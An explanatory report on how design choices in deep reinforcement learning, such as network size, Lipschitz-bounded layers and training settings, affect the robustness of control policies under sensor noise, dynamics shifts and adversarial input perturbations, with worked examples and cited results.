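# How design choices in deep reinforcement learning affect robustness

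## Deep reinforcement learning, its design choices and the meaning of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the parts that have to be learned. Researchers have applied it to video games, legged robots, robotic hands, traffic signals and power grids.

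Most of the training happens in simulation, because learning can take millions of steps and a half-trained controller could wreck a real machine. Running the trained controller on a real machine is called sim-to-real transfer. It rarely goes perfectly, since real motors wear, sensors are noisy and floors are more slippery than the simulated one. Robustness is, roughly, how well the controller works despite such differences. It depends on the learning algorithm, but also on many smaller decisions, such as the size of the network or the number of commands per second, which engineers usually make with the training score in mind.

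### The training loop

In a simulation of a walking robot, the state at each time step includes the position and velocity of every joint. The agent receives an observation, which may be the whole state or only part of it, such as joint angles from imperfect sensors or a camera image. A function called the policy maps the observation to an action, such as a torque for each motor. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, perhaps the distance covered in that step. An episode ends when the robot falls or reaches a step limit, often 1,000 steps.

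Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one when $\gamma=0.99$, and less than 1 percent as much when $\gamma=0.95$.

Many methods train both an actor, the network that serves as the policy, and a critic, a second network that estimates future return. In a typical round, the actor runs and the program records what happened. Training then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the critic estimated and less probable if they turned out worse, and it moves the critic's estimates towards the returns that followed. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, Chen, Hu and colleagues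 (2026) trained one such actor for two million steps in rounds of 2,048, or just under a thousand rounds, making ten passes over each round's data.

DQN and DDPG are two of the four algorithms that recur in the experiments. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, which trains a single network to estimate the return of each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from randomly drawn records of past steps. DQN needs a short list of actions, and Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and only three torque levels per joint already has 2,187 possible actions. Their algorithm, DDPG, adds an actor that outputs one exact action for each state. Training moves that action in whatever direction raises the return estimated by a second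 network, the critic.

PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), learns from fresh data and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round. Trainers of language models also use PPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the same objective. SAC reuses old data, as DDPG does, but gives the actor extra reward for keeping its actions random. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible".

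### What the builder decides

Choosing among these algorithms leaves most of the system open. A design choice is any decision that the builder fixes before or during training, and the choices fall into five groups, which the coming sections take in this order:

- The network: its size, its type, and how smoothly its output changes with its input. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave theirs a hidden size of 128 units by default.
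- Regularization, training noise and the entropy bonus, which is a training reward for keeping the choice of action random. Li and colleagues weighted the bonus at 0.01, while Chen and colleagues set it to 0 for PPO.
- Learning rates, the discount factor and the remaining training settings, including which saved copy of the network to keep. A discount factor of 0.99 is common.
- The interface between policy and machine: what an observation contains, how far back it reaches, what an action means and how often the policy issues one. Chen and colleagues' policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, issues 50 commands a second. Where a command is a target position for a joint, the builder also sets controller gains, the stiffness and damping with which a low-level controller pulls the joint there.
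- The training environments. Under domain randomization the simulator's physics or appearance varies during training, and for the G1 the contact friction ranged from 0.2 to 1.1. Robust RL algorithms, which alter the training objective or the data in order to withstand differences between training and use, belong here as well.

These decisions interact. For example, slowing the controller without changing the discount factor gives more weight to rewards further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third of its value. Those 100 steps last two seconds at 50 commands a second, but ten seconds at 10 commands a second.

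The PPO paper shows how such values are usually chosen. To decide how tightly to limit each update, Schulman and colleagues tried several limits on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds per task. A seed is the starting number for a run's randomness, and runs that differ only in their seed give different policies. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, a limit of 0.1 averaged 0.76, a limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82 and a limit of 0.3 averaged 0.70. With no limit or penalty, the average fell to -0.39. They kept 0.2, which later work has widely copied.

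That experiment does test a design choice, but the score was the total reward in the last 100 episodes of training. It shows which limit trains best, not which limit produces a robot that can handle a noisy sensor or a heavier load. The same experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the paper tests no other size. This report calls a design choice a "setting" when a paper doesn't vary it to see its effect, whether or not the paper states it. The same choice can therefore be a setting in one paper and studied in another, as with network size, which is a setting for Schulman and colleagues but one of the things Li and colleagues study.

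### Where training and use can differ

A shift is a difference between training and use. One way to sort shifts is to write out a single step of the loop as a product of probabilities, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, do:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

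From left to right, the factors give the state $s$, the observation $o$ of that state, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. Each factor can differ between training and use. Chen and colleagues use a more practical division into six classes, including separate classes for timing and task.

| Part of the loop | What changes | One test from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The readings that reach the policy | Random noise with standard deviation 0.10 |
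| Actions | The command that reaches the motors | A constant 0.05 added to every command |
| Dynamics | How the machine or its surroundings respond | Motor gearing at 80 percent of its training value |
| Timing | Delays and irregular control intervals | Commands take effect 8 milliseconds late |
| Reward | The feedback used for learning | Random noise with standard deviation 0.5 |
| Task | Goals, objects and their appearance | The goal moved by 0.25 metres |

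Once training ends, a policy no longer learns from reward, so changing the reward cannot affect its behavior. Chen and colleagues therefore apply reward shifts during training and test the resulting policies in normal conditions. For most of the other shifts in their standard control tests, they train the policy normally, freeze it, and then introduce the shift.

Class boundaries are partly conventional. Chen and colleagues classify noise on a motor command as an action shift, but Wibowo and colleagues put it under dynamics because it enters after the policy has produced its action. Wibowo and colleagues also add a class that is not among the six above, for changes in how hardware runs the policy, such as rounding the network's outputs more coarsely.

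Robustness can depend heavily on the class of shift. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, for a PPO policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy scored 5751 without noise, 3790 with noise of standard deviation 0.10 on its actions, and 901 with noise of the same standard deviation on its observations. As they note, equal standard deviations need not mean equally severe disturbances, so this is weak evidence that observation noise is generally more harmful than action noise, though it is good evidence that "robust to noise" is too vague a claim to test.

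Shifts also differ in how their size and direction are chosen. A random change is drawn from a probability distribution, either at every step (sensor noise) or once per episode (a sensor that reads slightly high throughout the episode). A fixed change sets a parameter to one stated value, such as the 80 percent gearing in the table. A worst-case change comes from a search, within some bound, for the most harmful disturbance. Chen and colleagues' observation attack, for instance, searches for the small errors in the readings that most alter the policy's output.

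Results for random and worst-case changes are not interchangeable, even when the bound is the same. In HalfCheetah, for example, random errors in the policy's 17 readings partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can shift every reading in a harmful direction at once.

### Measures of robustness, and how they disagree

Write $J(\pi,u)$ for the expected return of a fixed policy $\pi$ under conditions $u$. Let $u_0$ stand for the training conditions and $U$ for the set of shifts under test. Four quantities then cover most of what papers report:

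$$J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi)=J(\pi,u_0)$$

$$J_{\text{average}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\left[J(\pi,u)\right]$$

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\inf_{u\in U}J(\pi,u)$$

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi)-J_{\text{average}}(\pi)$$

The first measure is nominal performance, the average return in the conditions the agent was trained for. If training randomizes friction, those conditions include the whole range of friction used in training. The second and third measure robustness, which is how well a fixed policy performs under a stated set of shifts. The second is average performance over those shifts, and the third is performance in the worst case. Li and colleagues define robustness by the average. Chen and colleagues write their objective with the worst case, but their headline scores are averages over many shifts. The fourth is the generalization gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation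 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines as return in the training environments minus return in the test environments.

All four hold the policy fixed, so they exclude any further learning after deployment. If the discount factor is the design choice under study, the discounted return is a poor measure, because changing the discount factor also changes the measure. The undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode avoids this problem.

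Resilience is a separate property: how well a policy recovers from a disturbed state once the disturbance has ended. Li and colleagues measure it by starting an episode at time $t_u$ in a state $s_u$ that disturbance $u$ has left behind, drawn from a distribution $\rho_u$, and adding no further disturbance:

$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\left[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\middle|\;s_{t_u}=s_u\right]$$

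Their example is a city's power grid. Robustness is keeping the voltage stable despite noisy sensors, or maintaining part of the supply during an earthquake, while resilience is restoring service after the blackout. A controller can have either without the other. A walking policy might get up from any fall but stumble constantly when its sensors are noisy. Another might walk steadily despite the noise but be unable to get up after a fall, because it never started from the ground in training. Wibowo and colleagues also report recovery times, but their agents keep learning after the shift, so those times describe adaptation rather than the resilience of a fixed policy.

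The measures can rank the same agents in different orders. In an invented example, agent A scores 1000 in training conditions and averages 600 over ten shifts, B scores 700 and 650, and C scores 300 and 300. A has the highest nominal return, B has the highest average return under shift, and C has the smallest gap between the two, since it loses nothing while B loses 50 and A loses 400. Worst-case return can produce yet another order. If A scores 600 under every shift, C scores 300 under every shift, and B scores 700 under nine shifts and 200 under the tenth, then A ranks first, C second and B last, even though B still has the highest average.

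Agents like C do occur. In another set of benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues reproduce, CURL, a method for learning from camera images, succeeded about 86 percent of the time on simulated hand-manipulation tasks. After an easy change of colours it succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, and after a hard change 0.6 percent. Comparing only the two changed conditions would show almost no loss, because the success rate was already near zero after the easy change. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about the gap, noting that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

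They do see a case for the gap. Benchmark tasks often differ from the eventual application, and someone who needs to know in advance how a system will perform may prefer a small drop to a higher but less predictable score. They still advise looking first at return in the test conditions and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate methods that are otherwise close. This advice matters for design choices because any change that merely makes training worse, such as a network too small for the task, can shrink the gap without improving behaviour under any shift. "More robust" could describe A, B or C depending on the measure, so the following sections state which measure each comparison uses.

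## Why equal training scores can hide unequal robustness

Agents A, B and C had different training scores, but two policies can also earn the same return in training and then behave very differently when a motor weakens or an object changes colour. This problem is called underspecification. Many different trained models score equally well in training conditions but behave differently elsewhere, and the training score does not determine which of them a run produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) documented it in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

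### Equal test scores, unequal stress tests

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day illness fits them as well as a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness, since both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30 percent with the ten-day illness and under 5 percent with the two-day illness. The pair of values a fitting program returns depends on its starting value of $D$.

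To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

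The spread among the copies matters more here than the drop, because all 50 should have dropped by about the same amount if pixelation simply made the task harder or if the training data had caused the same flaw in every copy. The spread also depended on the test, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in some other models, but not in every case. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' judgments all had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, but the versions differed widely in how strongly they linked occupations with gender. In a model that classifies skin conditions, sampling noise could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types they examined.

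D'Amour and colleagues' test on hospital records comes closest to a study of design choices, because it varied the type of recurrent unit in the network as well as the random seed. They trained fifteen models, using five seeds for each of three unit types, and all predicted kidney injury about equally well on standard test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed lab tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the models performed worse and their scores differed more.

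### Evidence from trained agents

All of this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions affect what it observes next, so a small difference between two policies can grow over an episode. This is a reason to expect underspecification in reinforcement learning too, but there is less direct evidence for it.

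*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained 100 PPO agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. Only the seed differed between agents, and it set both the initial network weights and the training mazes. The test mazes replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, because the target had always been a yellow line.

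When the new line was red, most agents went for the gem. When it was green, many went for the line and others still went for the gem, and most of them navigated as efficiently as before. Part of the reason is probably that the network receives the red, green and blue parts of an image separately. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the line through either channel, and an agent that relies on green will also follow a green line. But agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

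Some behaviours were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone who trained ten agents with different seeds would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing this behaviour.

Agents with equal training scores can differ in robustness even when no finer measurement on the training task would tell them apart. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal driver, then compared them using a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of each outcome. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. They then gave five of these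 networks a longer task, and the probabilities of completing seven jobs were 1, 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0. Because the networks learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show how often PPO or SAC would produce such a group.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) saved 600 policies from training runs of PPO, SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG. They applied 1,000 alternative versions of one further training update to each policy and measured the return after each version. Among policies with similar average returns, some almost never failed, while others lost more than half of their usual return after as many as 10 percent of the updates. When a policy controlling a simulated walker failed, it typically walked normally until one misstep ended the episode.

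The disturbance in that experiment is a tiny change to the network's parameters, not to the physics. Rahn and colleagues suggest that the same fragility may contribute to sim-to-real transfer failures, which is plausible, but they did not test it. *Configuration Path Control* (2022) addresses walking robots more directly. It calls mean return a poor indicator of stability and instead measures how long a simulated biped withstands a growing disturbance.

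### A controller with one number to choose

A much simpler system shows how equal scores and unequal robustness can arise without any neural network. Let $x$ be a machine's distance from its target, starting at 1. The policy issues the command $u=-kx$, where the builder or the training run chooses the gain $k$. The machine responds with

$$x_{\text{next}}=x+bu=(1-bk)\,x$$

where $b$ is the strength of the motor. The cost is the sum of the squared distances, so lower is better:

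$$C(b,k)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}x_t^2=\frac{1}{1-(1-bk)^2}\qquad\text{for } 0<bk<2$$

Suppose training takes place at $b=1$. Each step leaves 20 percent of the distance to cover with $k=0.8$ and overshoots the target by 20 percent with $k=1.2$. Squaring removes the sign, so both gains have a cost of 1.042, and testing at $b=1$ cannot distinguish them by cost.

| Gain | Weak motor, $b=0.5$ | Training, $b=1$ | Strong motor, $b=1.6$ | Stronger motor, $b=1.7$ |
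|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0.8$ | 1.563 | 1.042 | 1.085 | 1.149 |
| $k=1.0$ | 1.333 | 1.000 | 1.563 | 1.961 |
| $k=1.2$ | 1.190 | 1.042 | 6.510 | diverges |

A stronger motor makes the overshoot worse. At $b=1.6$, each step with the gain of 1.2 moves the machine to the other side of the target, at 92 percent of its previous distance. At $b=1.7$, each swing is larger than the last. With a weaker motor, the ranking reverses because the cautious gain approaches the target too slowly. Which gain is more robust therefore depends on whether the motor might become stronger or weaker.

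The three gains score about the same at $b=1$, but their scores diverge as $b$ moves away from 1. This fits the finding that nominal and robust scores correlate less as disturbances grow. Similarly, policies trained with different real controller gains can score equally in simulation but differ in how well they transfer.

Longer training would not solve the problem. The single best gain at $b=1$ is $k=1$, but at $b=1.6$ its cost is 1.563, compared with 1.085 for the gain that scored slightly worse in training. Training on a range of motors would help, because the score would then reflect some of these differences, but an average can still hide a failure. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) gives cases, one of them with PPO, in which a locally optimal policy is unstable for some of the dynamics because the instability raises expected return over the whole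 range.

### A bound on the loss, and where it breaks down

It would be convenient to have one number per policy that says how much a change in physics can hurt it. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, propose a bound of this kind:

$$J(\pi_\theta;\omega_S)-J(\pi_\theta;\omega_T)\le L(\pi_\theta)\,\lVert\omega_S-\omega_T\rVert+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}(\theta)$$

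The left side is the generalization gap between the training physics $\omega_S$ and the new physics $\omega_T$. Here $\theta$ stands for the algorithm and its training settings, $L(\pi_\theta)$ is the sensitivity of the resulting policy, and $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ measures how far that policy falls short of the best one in training. This gap is at most the policy's sensitivity times the size of the physics change, plus an allowance for imperfect training.

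The bound assumes that return is Lipschitz continuous in the physics, meaning that each policy has a finite $L$ such that a physics change of size $d$ never alters its return by more than $Ld$. The bound follows directly from this assumption, even without the allowance for imperfect training. Finding $L$ is the difficult part, and Kong and colleagues approximate it by the slope of return at the training physics.

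In the motor example, the slope of the cost at $b=1$ accurately predicts the effect of a small change in $b$ but underestimates the effect of a large one. For $k=1.2$, the slope is 0.52. At $b=1.05$ it predicts a cost of 1.068, close to the true cost of 1.073. At $b=1.6$ it predicts 1.35, but the true cost is 6.51, so the cost rises more than 17 times as much as predicted.

The slope can also rank policies wrongly. Its size is 0.52 for $k=1.2$ and 0.35 for $k=0.8$, which makes the larger gain look more sensitive to any change in the motor. But at $b=0.5$, the cost rises by 0.52 for $k=0.8$ and by only 0.15 for $k=1.2$. The size of the slope leaves out its sign, which shows whether a stronger or a weaker motor raises the cost.

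Using the steepest slope anywhere between $b=1$ and $b=1.6$ instead gives a valid bound for $k=1.2$, but the bound is nearly useless because it allows the cost to rise by 56 when it actually rises by 5.5. If the range extends to $b=1.7$, no finite $L$ exists, because the cost becomes infinite at $b=5/3$.

Kong and colleagues tested transfer between two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, which compute contact forces by different methods. Switching between them is not a small change in one parameter, and the researchers inferred sensitivity from the gaps in return without measuring the slope or the distance between the simulators. Their experiments can therefore show that the gaps vary with training settings, but they only weakly support this approximation.

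The discounted return can fail to be smooth even when a system's states stay within fixed limits. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) studied deterministic systems of this kind in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. If two nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks later rewards, the return need not be Lipschitz continuous. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is a separation that grows by about 1 percent per step. If the separation grows by 10 percent per step, making the initial difference a million times smaller may reduce the difference in return only about fourfold.

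Wang and colleagues prove this for changes in the starting state and in the policy's parameters. The same danger should apply to changes in physics, because a motor strength that stays constant through an episode can be written as part of the starting state. They do not work out that case.

Designers can partly control this sensitivity. In *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would reach its goal without a collision, from estimates of its payload and the floor's friction. Their analysis implies that the predicted value changes smoothly with those quantities only if the policy does not react too sharply to them or to the robot's state, so they penalized large weights in the policy network and clipped them.

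### Settings chosen for their training score

Few settings are chosen for that kind of reason. More often, builders choose them by training score, as with PPO's update limit, without measuring any effect on robustness.

In the motor example, suppose that training adjusts $k$ gradually and stops as soon as the cost falls to 1.042. A run that starts from $k=0$ stops at 0.8, and a run that starts from $k=1.9$ stops at 1.2. The final score is the same, but the initial value determines whether the machine still works with a stronger motor. A small penalty on large commands would also favour one gain over the other. The squared commands sum to 0.67 for $k=0.8$ and to 1.50 for $k=1.2$, so training would prefer the lower gain. A builder who added the penalty, perhaps to save energy, would unintentionally make the machine more robust to stronger motors and less robust to weaker ones.

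D'Amour and colleagues expect the same of neural networks. They argue that initialization, the optimizer, batch size and learning rate can push training towards some solutions over others, so experiments that vary only the seed probably underestimate the problem. This was a conjecture for most of these settings, since their experiments mainly varied seeds.

Variation between seeds also makes it hard to tell whether a setting has any effect. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging models whose scores varied by about one percentage point from seed to seed. When two models differed by about one point, a claim that one was better had a high chance of being false, however large the test set. The same problem arises when comparing two learning rates with one trained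 policy each. More test episodes measure those two policies more precisely, but only more training runs can show whether the learning rate caused the difference.

When underspecification leaves many policies tied in training, a builder who knows what will change can choose among them with little or no loss in training score. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary case in which a kidney model trained without time stamps matched the original's standard test score. Likewise, someone who expects stronger motors can choose $k=0.8$ over $k=1.2$ and lose nothing at $b=1$.

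## The network: size, type and smoothness

In the motor example, the gain $k$ also determines how much a sensor error changes the command. The command is $u=-kx$, so a reading that is off by 0.1 shifts the command by 0.08 when $k=0.8$ and by 0.12 when $k=1.2$. A neural network has no single gain, so an error may have no effect on its output in one situation and be amplified a hundredfold in another. The size of the network and how its layers are built influence how large the amplification can be.

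### From an input error to an action error

A Lipschitz bound limits the amplification everywhere at once. A policy $\pi$ has a Lipschitz bound of $K$ if, for every pair of observations $o_1$ and $o_2$,

$$\lVert \pi(o_1)-\pi(o_2)\rVert\le K\,\lVert o_1-o_2\rVert$$

The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The smallest $K$ that satisfies this is the policy's Lipschitz constant. With $K=5$, an observation error of length 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.5.

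A tiny network with two readings and two hidden units shows how this works:

$$u=0.75\max(0,4x_1)+4\max(0,x_2)$$

When both readings are positive, the command is $3x_1+4x_2$, and the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. At $x_1=x_2=1$ the command is 7. An error of (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1 and raises the command to 7.5, the most the bound allows. An error of (0.08, -0.06) has the same length but leaves the command at 7. This is why random noise usually does less harm than a worst-case error of the same size.

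Computing the exact constant of a large network is usually infeasible, so builders use an upper bound. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor called the layer's spectral norm. The activation function applied to these sums usually adds no stretch, as with ReLU, the $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the example. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound.

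That bound can be very loose. In the example, the two layers have spectral norms of 4 and 4.07, and their product is 16.3, more than three times the true constant. The first layer mostly amplifies $x_1$ and the second mostly amplifies the unit that carries $x_2$, so they can't both amplify the same error by their full norms. The product also grows quickly with depth. If each layer can at most double a difference, the product is 16 for four layers and 64 for six.

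The Lipschitz constant of a policy differs from the sensitivity $L(\pi_\theta)$ in the previous section, which measures how return changes with physics. The motor policy with $k=0.8$ has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the one with $k=1.2$, yet it loses more return when the motor weakens. A policy that always issues the same command has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but could not control most machines.

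### Building the bound into the network

In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) compared four types of policy network that guarantee a chosen Lipschitz bound whatever weights training produces. The oldest, spectral normalization, divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and then scales the whole network to the chosen bound. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale the weights in a related way. Cayley layers use only matrices that preserve distances. Sandwich layers place the activation function between two matrices and constrain the combination, so a single matrix can increase distances as long as the whole layer does not.

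Spectral normalization relies on the product bound, so its bound is just as loose. If a builder used it to set a bound of 5 on the two-unit network above, the actual constant would be about 1.5. The network would be much smoother than intended, and perhaps too smooth for the task.

They first used PPO to train policies to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so small errors near the switching line can reverse the command. A Sandwich policy with a bound of 4 had an average return of -157, compared with -153 for an ordinary network. An attack of size 0.11 can change the bounded network's output by at most 0.44. Under this attack, the ordinary policy failed to keep the pendulum upright, while the bounded one succeeded with small oscillations. The same happened when readings were delayed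 by 0.1 seconds, which makes them inaccurate because the pendulum moves in the meantime.

Tightening the bound to 3 made performance worse even without a disturbance. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) gives the general reason: no single constant suits every region of the input space, so one global bound can exclude the best policy. A local bound, which may differ from region to region, is less restrictive.

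The second task was the Atari game Pong, played from images and scored from -21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues attacked each policy by searching, frame by frame, for the image change that most altered its output. The table shows some of their results, averaged over four training runs per design. "Measured sensitivity" is the largest amplification a search found, so the true constant is at least that large.

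| Network | Bound | Measured sensitivity | Normal score | Smallest random noise that beats it | Smallest attack that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | -19.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
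| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With Sandwich layers, a bound of 10 lowered the nominal score by 0.6 points, and an attack had to be at least ten times as large to win. The same bound with spectral normalization produced a policy that lost almost every point. Sandwich-layer policies with bounds of 20 and 100 had the same nominal score and could not be told apart by training score, but the one with the bound of 20 withstood an attack more than twice as large.

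Measured sensitivity alone predicts robustness poorly. The Sandwich network with a bound of 100 had a measured sensitivity 17 times lower than the ordinary network's, but the attack needed to beat it was only about twice as large, and the random noise only 7 percent larger. This is possibly because the largest amplification occurs on images that rarely arise in play. It is also uncertain exactly how much tight bounds reduce performance, because Barbara and colleagues used the default settings for ordinary convolutional networks throughout and suspect that the policies with a bound of 5 had not finished training.

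*Neural-ESO* (2026), which covers learning-based control in general rather than reinforcement learning specifically, finds the same trade-off in a robot controller. It compares four Lipschitz constants for a learned component. With a constant of 1.0, the controller had the smallest tracking error in normal conditions, 0.37 cm, but its error under shift was 1.53 cm. With a constant of 0.5, the error was 0.71 cm in normal conditions and 0.63 cm under shift. The rest of the paper uses 1.0 because it was the most accurate in normal conditions.

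*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on smooth policies for humanoid robots mainly aimed to stop jerky, oscillating movement. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies spectral normalization, the oldest of the four constructions, to a walking policy. A robot that moves smoothly in normal conditions may also tolerate sensor errors better, but that needs to be tested separately.

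### Larger networks and unsafe inputs

All builders choose a network size, though few impose a bound. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measures what share of a policy's input space leads to an unsafe action, and how that share varies with network size.

They used two tasks. In Jumping World, an agent crosses a grid to a target with the help of four obstacle sensors, and its position readings are off by up to half a cell. In the navigation task, a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, travels to a target without a map, using 15 distance readings and the target's direction and distance. The safety rules are simple. In Jumping World, for example, the agent must not move towards an obstacle that its sensor has detected.

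To find violations, their program takes a box of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs the network could produce. The box is safe if the ranges show that the network obeys the rule everywhere in it, and unsafe if they show that the network breaks the rule everywhere. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces until it gets an answer or the pieces become negligibly small. The "adversarial rate" is the unsafe share of the input space.

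Ordinary testing missed these regions. Jumping World policies from five seeds had no collisions in about 120,000 actions each, but between 0.05 and 0.09 percent of their input space was unsafe. When started near unsafe inputs, the agents collided in 1 to 2 percent of cases. The navigation policies collided 1 to 2 percent of the time in normal tests and 17 to 23 percent of the time near their own unsafe inputs. Near one policy's unsafe inputs, the other four collided only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Each seed had its own unsafe regions, as underspecification would suggest.

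To compare network sizes, Corsi and colleagues kept only policies that passed a 95 percent performance threshold and averaged the results of the four best for each size. The table shows the percentage of the input space that was unsafe, with standard deviations.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Jumping World | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
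| 4 × 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

The share rises with size in both tasks. The last two increases in size change width and depth separately. Doubling the width of a four-layer network raised the navigation figure from 2.14 to 2.52, well within the spread between policies, and then adding two layers raised it to 4.59. Depth would be more dangerous than width if amplification compounds from layer to layer, but four policies per size are too few to establish that. The sizes are slightly uncertain, since the text of the paper gives a range of 32 to 528 hidden neurons and a 6 × 256 network has 1,536.

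If large networks have more unsafe inputs, removing weights after training might help. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a result in this direction. For observation errors of size at most $\varepsilon$, they bound the worst-case loss of discounted return by

$$\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

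Here $\tilde L$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant calculated from the sizes of its weights, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $c$ depends on how the policy draws its actions. Setting a weight to zero never increases $\tilde L$, so it never increases the bound.

The title overstates this result, because a smaller bound does not imply a smaller loss, and pruning can make a layer more sensitive. For example, a layer that computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ stretches any difference between inputs by a factor of 1.41. If pruning removes the weight of -1, the second output becomes $x_1$, and the layer can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.62, even though its part of $\tilde L$ falls from 2 to 1.73.

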